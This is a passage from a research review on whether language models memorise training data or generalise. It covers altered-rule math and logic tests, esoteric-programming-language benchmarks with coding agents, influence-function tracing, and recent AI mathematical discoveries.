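### Changed rules after reinforcement learning

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested whether models trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning can still solve problems when a rule is changed. They trained two Qwen2.5 models on MATH and used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite some of the test problems, replacing a real mathematical rule with an invented one stated in the problem. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on the standard test and 41.2% on the rewritten problems. The 3-billion-parameter model scored 64.2% and 36.0%.

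In one rewritten problem, the solver must count a number's divisors by adding one to each exponent in its prime factorisation and summing the results. For 12, which is 2² × 3, this gives 3 + 2 = 5. The model multiplied the results instead, as the real rule requires, and answered 6. Another problem defines average speed as time divided by distance, but the model divided distance by time. These errors are what we would expect from a model that applies the usual rule by default.

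Some of the new problems are faulty, though. The official answer to the speed problem is "1/60 km/h", although dividing hours by kilometres cannot give kilometres per hour. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the problems and judged about 93% to be clear and 95% to be solvable, so faulty problems probably explain only a small part of the fall. The paper does not report how the models scored on the rewritten problems before reinforcement learning, so the comparison does not show that this training caused the habit.

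In another experiment in the paper, the 7B model scored 74.0% on the MATH test problems whether the researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on those problems or on separate ones. With finetuning on answers, a model trained on the test problems scored 64.2%, while one trained on separate problems scored 23.6%. The reinforcement learning therefore seems to have stored few answers to particular problems, although some may have been in the base model's pretraining data. It is more likely that a general habit of using the normal rule failed to transfer.

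### A memorisation score for logic puzzles

The tests so far compare average accuracy on two sets of problems. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2024) instead checks, puzzle by puzzle, whether a model that solves the original can still solve it after a small change. The puzzles are about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, A says "We are both knaves" and B says "A is a knave". A knight could not say they are both knaves, so A is a knave. A's statement is therefore false, which makes B a knight. If A's statement becomes "At least one of us is a knave", A is the knight and B is the knave.

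Their memorisation score is

score = accuracy × (1 − consistency)

where consistency is the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 puzzles, and 54 of those 90 after a change. Its consistency is 54/90 = 0.6, and its score is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. In other words, 36 of the 100 puzzles were ones it could solve only in their original form.

An unreliable solver can also get a high score without memorising anything. If a model has a 60% chance of solving any puzzle, changed or not, and its errors are independent, its score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The score is therefore most useful for comparing puzzles the model was trained on with similar ones it was not. Xie and colleagues made this comparison after finetuning Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles at a time. Scores were generally higher on the training puzzles, reaching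 about 0.5 for puzzles with eight people.

The finetuned models had also learned to reason better. Even when trained only on questions and final answers, they improved on new puzzles, including ones with more or fewer people than the training puzzles had. Their accuracy on new puzzles kept rising as they memorised more of the training puzzles.

Memorisation and reliability can increase together because the memorisation score depends partly on how many puzzles a model solves. Early in training, a model might solve 20% of the training puzzles and fail 90% of those after a change, for a score of 0.18. Later it might solve 90% and fail half of those after a change, for a score of 0.45. It would then solve 45% of the puzzles both before and after the change, up from 2%. Llama 3 8B followed this pattern, as its score rose while its failure rate on changed versions of the puzzles it had solved fell.

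Changing the meaning of the words had a much stronger effect. When the prompt said that knights always lie and knaves tell the truth, accuracy dropped almost to zero. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models did not apply the new definition because they associate knights with honesty. Before finetuning, most models also did poorly on the ordinary puzzles. The best of these models scored 11% on puzzles with eight people, while o1, which was trained to reason, scored 86%.

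### Models from 2026

In *BrainBench*, Tang (2026) tested more recent models on 100 short questions in which the usual response to a similar-sounding situation is wrong. One asks whether to walk or drive to return a rental car to an agency across the street. People normally walk such a short distance, but the car has to get there. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored 80.3% and GPT-5.4 scored 74.0%, while the older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. The large failures of earlier models are therefore a poor guide to how current models perform, and developers have released stronger models since the test.

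Tang attributes the remaining errors to surface patterns that usually give the right answer. This fits the evidence from altered puzzles, but BrainBench has no matching set of ordinary questions, so it cannot show how much accuracy falls when the expected answer changes. It also has no human scores. All eight models got the same three questions wrong on every attempt, which could mean either that the models share a weakness or that the questions are faulty.

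Extended thinking raised the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by only about 3 percentage points. It appeared to improve answers about social intentions but worsen answers to some other questions, such as those that depend on the scope of a word. These differences are uncertain because each category has only five questions. The paper describes ten attempts at each question, but its totals of 300 responses per model imply three attempts, or 15 responses per category, so a fall of 20 percentage points is a difference of three responses.

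## Programming in rare languages, with and without tools

Programming languages let researchers vary how common a task is while keeping the problem the same. For example, a program that adds two numbers can be written in Python, which is used in millions of public code repositories, or in a language that only a few hobbyists use. Two linked studies from 2026 found that leading models nearly always failed in such obscure languages when they had only the documentation. With tools for editing files and running code, the best models solved almost all the problems. In the hardest languages, they mostly did this by writing a Python program that generated the obscure code, which turned the rare task into a common one.

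### The same problems in five obscure languages

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) sets 80 short problems in five "esoteric" languages, which their inventors made strange on purpose. Brainfuck has eight single-symbol commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change their values. A Befunge-98 program is a grid of characters that the computer can read in four directions. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like the script of a play, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions.

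The researchers used the number of repositories tagged with each language on GitHub, a site for sharing code, as a stand-in for the language's frequency in training data. Python had about 340 times as many as Brainfuck and over 60,000 times as many as Shakespeare.

The problems range from adding two integers to counting the pairs in a list that are out of order, and a program must pass six tests to count as a solution. The researchers tested GPT-5.4 and o4-mini from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The top models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. In the obscure languages, with documentation in the prompt, scores ranged from 0 to 11.2%, and the models solved almost no problems above the easiest of four difficulty levels. Reasoning helps models recall rare facts, but GPT-5.4 scored within this range even at its "xhigh" reasoning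 setting.

Putting three solved examples in the prompt added 0.8 percentage points, according to the paper, which matches the gain in the best score for each language. Averaged over all five models, the gain in the paper's results is only about 0.3 points. The examples have the same names as benchmark problems, such as "Sum Two Integers". If those problems still counted towards the score, a model could have reached 3.8% by copying the examples, but no model solved any problems in Whitespace.

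Examples can help more when the rare language resembles a common one. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (2025) reports that adding verified solutions to the prompt raised accuracy from 17% to 31% in Pyth and from 51% to 65% in Minipy. Sharma and Chopra point out that both languages derive from Python, so the examples let a model reuse what it has already learned.

The models' Brainfuck programs usually ran but gave the wrong output, much as GPT-4 could state a changed rule of Python without applying it reliably. Their Whitespace programs never ran. Even when told to output only spaces, tabs and line breaks, GPT-5.4 put an English introduction before the code. Sharma and Chopra suggest that models fail on syntax in the rarest languages and on logic in the less rare ones. Their repository counts don't fit this well, because Whitespace has more repositories (125) than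 Befunge-98 (86), the language in which models did best.

### What changes when the model can run its code

In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) gave the same problems to six coding agents, which are models connected to software for editing files and running commands. They left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the program that runs the code, was too slow. Each agent worked through the 80 problems for a language in one session and kept its files from one problem to the next. It could run programs any number of times but submit only three times per problem, and each submission revealed only how many of the six hidden tests the program passed.

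The agents' average scores over the four languages were 99.7% for GPT-5.4 xhigh, 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.6, 66.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 32.5% for GPT-5.4 mini, 24.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 11.3% for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-Bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix real problems in Python projects, the same six agents score within 7 points of one another. The table combines the two studies' results for GPT-5.4 xhigh.

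| Language | Tagged repositories | One attempt | Up to five rounds of feedback | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 0% | 1.2% | not tested |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

In the first study, the model saw the results of its failed tests and rewrote the program, but this feedback alone helped little. The agent could also choose its own test inputs, save useful code and take as many turns as it needed. The very low scores in the first study therefore reflect both the model's knowledge of the languages and the way it had to work.

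Allowing more test runs helped only some agents. As the researchers raised the limit from three runs per problem to unlimited, Opus 4.6 solved more Brainfuck and Befunge-98 problems, while Haiku 4.5 solved very few at any limit. Developers have since released stronger models, but no scores for them seem to be available yet. Sharma and Chopra planned to rerun their benchmark on 1 November 2026.

### Using Python to write Brainfuck

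Adding two integers shows why Brainfuck is awkward. A program receives the input "5 7" as characters, with the codes 53, 32 and 55. It has to subtract 48 from the codes of the two digits to get 5 and 7, add them, split 12 into 1 and 2, and turn each back into a character. A cell holds only values from 0 to 255, so larger numbers need a separate cell for each digit and a way to carry. Brainfuck also has no named variables. The code `>[-<+>]<` adds the value of one cell to the cell on its left by repeatedly subtracting 1 from the first and adding 1 to the second, but only if it starts at the correct cell.

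Opus 4.6 first submitted a 1,884-character Brainfuck program, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that tracked the current cell and generated the Brainfuck symbols. To get from cell 2 to cell 6, for example, such a generator outputs `>>>>`. The resulting 24,500-character program passed all six tests, and Opus reused the Python code for later problems. The paper's two accounts agree that a generator produced the passing program, but they differ on the first attempt. A table lists it as hand-written, while a transcript that ends with a program of the same size shows Opus using a simpler generator from the start.

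Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes another program. To find out how much it mattered, Sharma and colleagues made the two strongest agents write Brainfuck directly, and also tried generators in other languages. The table shows how many of the 80 Brainfuck problems each agent solved.

| How the agent produced Brainfuck | GPT-5.4 xhigh | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Python generator | 79 | 64 |
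| JavaScript generator | 77 | 63 |
| Rust generator | 79 | 55 |
| Direct writing | 29 | 27 |

The benefit of generators does not depend on Python, since generators in two other widely used languages worked nearly as well. Agents that had to write programs directly lost more than half of their solutions, but the ban on generators also took away their command line and the other ways of working it allowed. Sharma and colleagues report on their project page that the ban barely affected results in Whitespace and Shakespeare, which suggests that losing the command line was not the main problem. The loss could still have mattered more in Brainfuck, where programs are long and easy to break.

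Agents can also succeed without a generator, although the evidence for Whitespace is conflicting. The project page says the agents solved it without one, but according to the paper's appendix, Opus wrote an 84-line program to generate Whitespace code before attempting the first problem. If the ban really made little difference, that program was convenient but not necessary. The evidence is clearer for Shakespeare, which the strongest agents mostly wrote directly. GPT-5.4 solved all 80 problems and Opus solved 70, so conversion into a familiar language cannot fully explain their success.

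### Written advice and a helper library

Weaker agents might not think of writing a generator. To test this, Sharma and colleagues gave three of them written advice, based mainly on Opus's sessions, to write a generator, build reusable parts and test them before submitting. In a further test, they added a small library of working code that contained no solutions to the problems. The table again shows problems solved out of 80.

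| Agent and language | No help | Advice | Advice and library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Brainfuck | 12 | 12 | 64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Brainfuck | 5 | 8 | 53 |
| Haiku 4.5, Brainfuck | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Befunge-98 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Befunge-98 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5, Befunge-98 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice made almost no difference, so the weaker agents' main difficulty was writing working code. The Brainfuck library included some of the hardest parts, such as routines for decimal arithmetic and printing numbers. Sonnet's rise from 12 to 64 therefore shows that it could combine the library's routines, but not that it could have written them.

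GPT-5.4 mini's gain in Befunge-98 is harder to explain. The library for that language contained only a simulator for running programs, and the agents already had an interpreter, so the gain can't have come from ready-made code for generating Befunge.

### Rare languages that are not hard by design

The obscure languages are difficult as well as rare, and either property could cause the failures. Sharma and Chopra argue that difficulty alone is an unlikely cause, since AI systems have solved olympiad problems and made mathematical discoveries. But a model can be good at mathematics and still lose its place in thousands of Brainfuck symbols. One of the researchers solved most of the problems using only the documentation and an interpreter, which shows that they are solvable. However, the models in the first study had to write each program without running it themselves.

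Ordinary languages that are new or little used make a better comparison. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, translated the same problems into nine languages and tested models without giving them documentation. The table shows accuracy on the 227 hardest problems.

| Language | Public repositories | o3-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 21.5 million | 88.9% | 77.7% |
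| Java | 18.7 million | 86.4% | 59.3% |
| R | 981,000 | 80.1% | 55.0% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 69.1% | 65.4% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 84.0% | 53.8% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 73.2% | 52.4% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 52.1% | 32.3% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.2% | 1.0% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 1.1% | 0.9% |

Python has almost a thousand times as many repositories as Racket, but o3-mini still solved about half the problems in Racket. Accuracy was far lower in Gleam and MoonBit, whose first stable versions came out after these models' training data ended. Both are general-purpose languages and were not designed to be confusing. Most of the failed programs in these two languages had syntax errors, so a model can score close to zero simply because it has not learned a language's syntax.

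o3-mini's high score in Haskell shows that performance depends on more than the number of repositories in a language. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that similarity to a common language also helps. For example, many models could write a MoonBit function for the volume of a cube because its one line of code would also work in Java.

Some benchmarks seem to show no disadvantage for rare languages, but their comparisons are weaker. In *AutoCodeBench* (2025), models averaged 50.4–53.8% in popular languages and 45.3–62.0% in "low-resource" ones. However, its developers had removed problems that a weaker model could solve, which probably left more easy problems in the languages that model was worst at. *A Multi-Language Object-Oriented Programming Benchmark for Large Language Models* (2025) also did not find that models were more accurate in more widely used languages, but its less-used languages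 include C# and PHP, which are not rare.

Giagnorio and colleagues also tested the effect of frequency more directly, by continuing to pretrain open Qwen models on about 28 million tokens of Gleam and 14 million of MoonBit. Accuracy on the hardest problems rose from around 1% or less to about 15%. These were base models, which are poor at following instructions, so the researchers then added to their parameters the difference between the instruction-following version and the original base model. The combined model solved more than 25%. The languages were no easier than before, so scarcity of training data must have caused part of the original failure.

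A comparison with Idris suggests that a language's difficulty matters too. Idris is a little-used language with strict rules about types, which specify what kind of data each part of a program handles. In *Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation*, Li and Krishnamachari (2026) found that GPT-5 solved 22 of 56 Idris exercises (39%) without help, compared with 45 of 50 in Python and 35 of 47 in Erlang. By their count, Python has over 10,000 times as many repositories as Idris, a much larger gap than between Python and Brainfuck. Yet GPT-5 did far better on Idris than the newer GPT-5.4 did on Brainfuck, where it solved 2.5% of the problems in one attempt. The two studies counted repositories differently and used different exercises, and a sample Idris prompt already contains a finished solution. Even so, the contrast is large enough to suggest that Brainfuck's design accounts for much of the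 difficulty.

### Documentation and error messages

Feedback helped much more in Idris than in the first study of obscure languages. Showing GPT-5 the tests it had failed raised its total only to 27 exercises, and giving it the reference manual raised it to 34. It solved 54 when it could revise each program up to 20 times using failed tests and error messages from the compiler, the software that checks and translates the code. On difficult exercises, most revisions fixed compiler errors, and programs needed few further changes once they compiled. The researchers did not give GPT-5 the same number of attempts in Python, so some of the gain may come from extra tries.

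In *Bridging the Knowledge Void*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of documentation and running code in Cangjie, a general-purpose language that Huawei released in 2024. They translated 155 problems from HumanEval, a common Python benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% unaided, 66% when it could search the documentation repeatedly, and 82% as an agent that could also run code. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max solved 8%, 53% and 74% under the same three conditions. The Qwen agent's accuracy fell by 20 percentage points when it could not run and check programs, and by the same amount when it lost its main documentation search instead.

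The models in these experiments wrote Idris and Cangjie code directly, without a generator. They probably knew how to solve many of the problems in Python, so during the task they mainly had to learn how to express those solutions in an unfamiliar language.

### Reliance on familiar languages or adaptation to new ones

One interpretation of the Brainfuck results is that the agents still depend on common tasks. They did the difficult bookkeeping in languages that were common in their training data, and their scores fell by more than half when they could not use those languages. The training data may also include existing programs that generate Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues do not claim that the rare languages were new to the models.

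Sharma and colleagues instead favour the view that the strongest agents build a working model of the unfamiliar language. A Python program that generates Brainfuck is useful only if it correctly represents what each Brainfuck command does, and knowing Python is not enough to get this right. The agent also has to choose how to arrange the memory, find out why a program failed and correct the generator. A human programmer might reasonably take the same approach, so using a familiar language does not in itself show shallow ability.

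The two interpretations are compatible. Models write long programs much more reliably in familiar languages, which explains why banning generators had a large effect in Brainfuck. The results in Shakespeare, Idris and Cangjie show that models can also write a rare language directly when given documentation or feedback. Tools therefore reduce the disadvantage of rarity, but models still need common skills, such as programming in Python or interpreting an error message.

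None of these studies shows how much an agent could learn about a language absent from its training data. As Sharma and Chopra acknowledge, separating rarity from difficulty would take a controlled experiment with an invented language. Researchers could keep its syntax fixed, vary how many examples a model trains on, and test the model with and without tools.

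## Tracing answers to training documents, and results that had no document to copy

Counting examples shows how common a task is in the training data, but not which examples affected a given answer. Influence methods estimate how an answer would change if a document were removed from the training data. Their results suggest that models rely on different kinds of text for facts and for reasoning, though the estimates are often unreliable for single documents. Research problems newly solved by models offer separate evidence, because no training document could contain a solution that nobody had found.

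### How influence methods work

The surest way to measure a document's influence is to retrain the model without it, as in the definition of counterfactual memorisation. This takes far too much computation for a large model, so influence functions estimate the result from a single trained model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, write the influence of a document z on the answer to a question q as

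I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the gradients of the loss on the document and on the answer. If they point the same way, training on the document also makes the answer more likely. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. Dividing by it gives more weight to directions that the rest of the data hardly constrains, because removing one document can shift the parameters furthest in those directions.

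Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient is (2, 2) for the document and (1, 1) for the answer. Without the Hessian, the dot product of the gradients is 4, and each parameter contributes half. If the curvature is 100 for the first parameter and 1 for the second, the influence is 2/100 + 2/1 = 2.02, and nearly all of it comes from the parameter with low curvature.

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so every practical method approximates it. The simplest ignores curvature and compares only gradients. K-FAC and its refinement, EK-FAC, break the Hessian into much smaller matrices for each layer, while TrackStar builds a substitute from compressed gradients.

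### Where the estimates fail

The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which rarely happens with large models. It also scores each document separately, so when several documents state the same fact, it can give all of them a low score, as counterfactual memorisation can. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that the methods performed poorly across various tasks, and suggested that earlier successes came more from the choice of case studies than from accurate computation.

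Sindlinger and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained pairs of small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removing the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact from one model's data. For each question that only the model with the full data got right, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences contained the pattern or fact. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and 35% for facts. An ordinary keyword search found the reflexives every time.

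For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two entities, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. The sentences that didn't mention both may not all be mistakes. Removing the supporting sentences only lowered accuracy on well-covered facts from 20.5% to 17.3%, so the model could answer many questions without them, perhaps because some answers are likely in general.

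In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested a method that follows a document's effect through each step of training. They trained small models on web text and synthetic arithmetic, predicted the effect of removing blocks of text, and retrained without those blocks to check the predictions. Over a whole training run, the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.2, which did not differ significantly from chance. Over 100-step windows in their larger model, it was between 0.86 and 0.99.

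Even there, the ranking of individual blocks barely carried over to another run with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser, with a correlation below 0.1. Patterns across whole types of text, such as worked examples, did carry over. A claim that one document taught a model a skill therefore applies at best to one training run, and claims about types of text are safer.

Influence scores can also be a poor guide to which training examples developers should delete. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove behaviours that OLMo models acquire in finetuning, such as using bold type or presenting both sides of an argument. They deleted the examples that seemed most responsible and retrained the models, but most of the behaviours hardly changed.

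### Answers in one set of documents, methods in another

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) reported a clear contrast between facts and reasoning. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and used EK-FAC to rank 5 million passages from the pretraining data by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was when the Beinecke Library opened. The reasoning questions covered two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations.

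The researchers then searched the 500 most influential passages for each answer. With the smaller model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. With the larger one, the figures were 30% and 0%. For reasoning questions, they counted an answer as found even if its steps were spread over several passages.

The passages that influenced answers to reasoning questions often showed a method instead. Code or mathematics for calculating a slope appeared among the 100 most influential passages for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. A passage that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. Most factual questions showed no such overlap, and neither did most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning, so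 similar wording does not explain the pattern.

The sample contained only 2.5 billion tokens, a tiny part of a modern pretraining set. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents the sample missed. They think this is unlikely, because the sample contained steps from 13 of the 20 arithmetic solutions, and those passages did not rank highly.

Redundancy is a more serious difficulty, at least for arithmetic. So many documents state that 7 − 4 = 3 that a model could have memorised the sum without depending much on any one of them. Such memorisation is less plausible for slopes, where the influential passages give a general formula. The study also ignored finetuning data, which can contain many problems like those in a test. Its evidence suggests that models use general procedures for simple, common kinds of mathematics, but Ruis and colleagues do not claim that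 models never retrieve solutions.

### Matching a model's probabilities to corpus counts

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024) found a similar contrast in *Generalization v.s. Memorization* by counting how often pairs of related question and answer phrases occurred in the same document of the Pile. If 1,000 documents contain the question phrase and 600 of those also contain the answer phrase, the answer phrase has a probability of 0.6 given the question phrase. The researchers compared these probabilities with those from the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile.

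The two sets of probabilities matched best on trivia questions, where the rank correlation exceeded 0.35. They matched less well on the reasoning parts of MMLU, and showed no significant match on translation or GSM8K's school arithmetic. In larger models, the match was closer for trivia but weaker for MMLU.

Wang, Antoniades and colleagues describe a weaker match between a model's probabilities and the corpus counts as greater generalisation. This can mislead, because a model that produced nonsense would also match poorly. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so the arithmetic result shows little about how a capable model reasons. Translation accuracy also rose with the number of related phrase pairs, even though the probabilities did not match, so common material can evidently help a model that does not reproduce its statistics.

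Some later evidence complicates the division between knowledge and reasoning. In *Lexical Popularity*, Ruzzetti, Zanzotto and Caselli (2026) replaced nouns and verbs in test questions with synonyms that were usually rarer in the training data. On three tests of everyday reasoning and text comprehension, Pythia and OLMo models generally lost between 16% and 28% of their original accuracy. Accuracy fell less on most grammar tests. However, dictionary synonyms can sound odd in context, and the researchers relied on another language model to judge whether the meaning had stayed the same.

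### Tracing social reasoning in OLMo 3

Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, avoided the weakness of single-document scores by averaging them. They sorted documents from OLMo 3's pretraining data into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and used TrackStar to estimate the influence of 5.68 million documents. Their four benchmarks covered social reasoning (SocialIQA), science reasoning (ARC-Challenge), and knowledge of social science and STEM subjects (both from MMLU).

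SocialIQA, the social reasoning benchmark, had a pattern of influence over the bins that correlated at most 0.22 with any other benchmark's, while the other three had correlations of 0.76 to 0.86 with one another. Literature, social life and question-and-answer pages had more influence on SocialIQA, while documentation and technical writing had more influence on the others. Science reasoning resembled the two knowledge tests, so the split is not simply between reasoning and knowledge.

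To check whether the influential documents mattered, the researchers made the model "unlearn" them by training it further to predict those documents badly while trying to preserve its other abilities. They compared this with unlearning random documents on the same topic, in 72 matched pairs per benchmark. The table shows how much more accuracy the model lost from unlearning the influential documents than from unlearning the random ones.

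| Benchmark | Median extra loss of accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 pp | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 0.20 pp | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 0.17 pp | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 pp | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The check clearly supports the estimates only for social reasoning, and the effect is small even there. For science reasoning, unlearning random documents did slightly more damage. One possible reason is that the bins leave out the separate collections of code, mathematics, scientific papers and Wikipedia, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?* (2026). Ruis and colleagues had found code and mathematics among the most influential sources for reasoning, so the study may have excluded the documents that matter most for ARC-Challenge.

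Unlearning has its own bias. Ai2, the institute behind OLMo, describes work by Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach that found facts common in the pretraining data were harder to erase. A skill that weakens only slightly after unlearning may therefore have support from many documents, so the small change doesn't show that the chosen documents were irrelevant.

### What reasoning text adds to pretraining

If models learn methods from some documents and facts from others, they should be able to apply a method to facts that never appeared alongside it. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, using an artificial world of 64 places and 8 kinds of move. Each fact gives the place that one move leads to from one starting place. They trained a one-layer transformer on every fact separately, and on chains of reasoning that used only some of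 the facts. The test chains included facts that the model had seen in training only on their own.

Training on a mixture of single facts and chains gave higher accuracy than training on either alone. The best share of single facts was generally larger when the chains were longer, because each long chain uses more of a fixed training budget, so the model risks missing facts that the chains do not cover. The best share tended to fall when the researchers excluded more facts from the chains. In the paper's experiments with ordinary language and mathematical text, the best mixture also depended on the difficulty and coverage of the reasoning data.

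The timing of reasoning data also seems to matter. Huang, Zhang and colleagues cite work by Akter and others, who found that including reasoning examples in pretraining gave benefits that adding the same examples later could not fully provide. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) trained models on abstract procedural data before they saw any language, code or mathematics. This improved later training in several domains, even though the procedural data contain no facts about the world.

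Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues ran an arithmetic experiment in which they controlled all the examples. They trained models on single operations and on problems that multiply and then add, but never on problems that add and then multiply. The larger model still solved all 200 test problems of the missing kind, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. Models trained only on web text solved none.

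When the researchers deleted the worked examples partway through training, the model did not learn the skill at all. When they deleted the same amount of data at random, it solved 148 of the 200 problems on average. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so deleting them also removed practice with that format. The model succeeded only on numbers in the range it had trained on. It had learned to reorder two familiar operations, which is more than recall but still close to its training data.

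### Mathematical results that nobody had

Problems that mathematicians had failed to solve are a harder test of the same ability. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow only slightly faster than n. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the disproof. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the system behind OpenAI's May result as a general-purpose reasoning model that succeeded in one shot.

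Two months later, in July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, having found it with Claude Fable 5. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) cites this result. The conjecture was that if a function uses polynomials to send each point to another point, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another set of polynomials must reverse the function. Checking a counterexample involves calculating the determinant and showing that the function sends two different points to the same place. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that verification is extremely quick, but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find the example.

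These results show that a model can solve a problem without copying a finished solution, since none existed to memorise. The models may still have recombined known methods. Their training data probably contain most published mathematics, so they may include a technique from one field that settles a question in another. Human mathematicians also make discoveries this way, so a known technique in a proof is weak evidence that its discoverer lacked insight.

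These two successes were not isolated. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by the LessWrong writer djbinder, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in all of 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so models are not succeeding mainly by finding them. But the problems that papers mention most also tend to have the most published partial results, which give a model the most material to recombine.

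### Research tasks where models reused old ideas

Models did much worse when Epoch AI, a research group, asked them to invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) compared their work with a recent human method that two of the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models that already knew of the method did better but still did not fully solve the task.

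This comparison suggests that exposure to the idea helped, although the newer models may also have been stronger in other ways. It also shows that knowing about a method is not enough to carry it out. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own research, and the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stay with their first attempts.

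The contrast with mathematics may have as much to do with feedback as with originality. A model can check many steps of a proof by reasoning alone, while testing a new training method requires slow, expensive and noisy experiments. Fable 5 did badly on Epoch AI's task but found the Jacobian counterexample, so neither result is a good measure of its general ability to come up with new ideas.

Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether an idea was new to the model. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, formerly a doctoral researcher in Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 2026).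 He did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people guided the search. Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not read them.

A search of published papers cannot settle such a dispute, because the possible source is a private conversation. Investigators would need the training records, the agents' prompts and a log of who had access to what. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) had anticipated that people would have trouble agreeing on what counts as a scientific discovery by an AI.

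### Facts seen once and later discoveries

Uzunoglu and colleagues looked for a property of training data that predicts discovery. They started from Kalai and Vempala's bound on hallucination, which uses the share of facts that appear exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen. Unseen statements include discoveries as well as falsehoods. The original theory treats every unseen statement as equally likely to be true, which makes discovery very unlikely, so they added a "frontier" of plausible candidates. Each candidate has a probability between α and β of being true, given the training data.

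If the candidates that a model proposes are true with average probability γ, it makes γ/(1 − γ) discoveries for each false candidate. At γ = 0.2, that is one discovery for every four falsehoods. The theory also sets a ceiling on the probability that the model gives to discoveries:

discovery ≤ β(M + C + √(3 ln(3/δ)/N))

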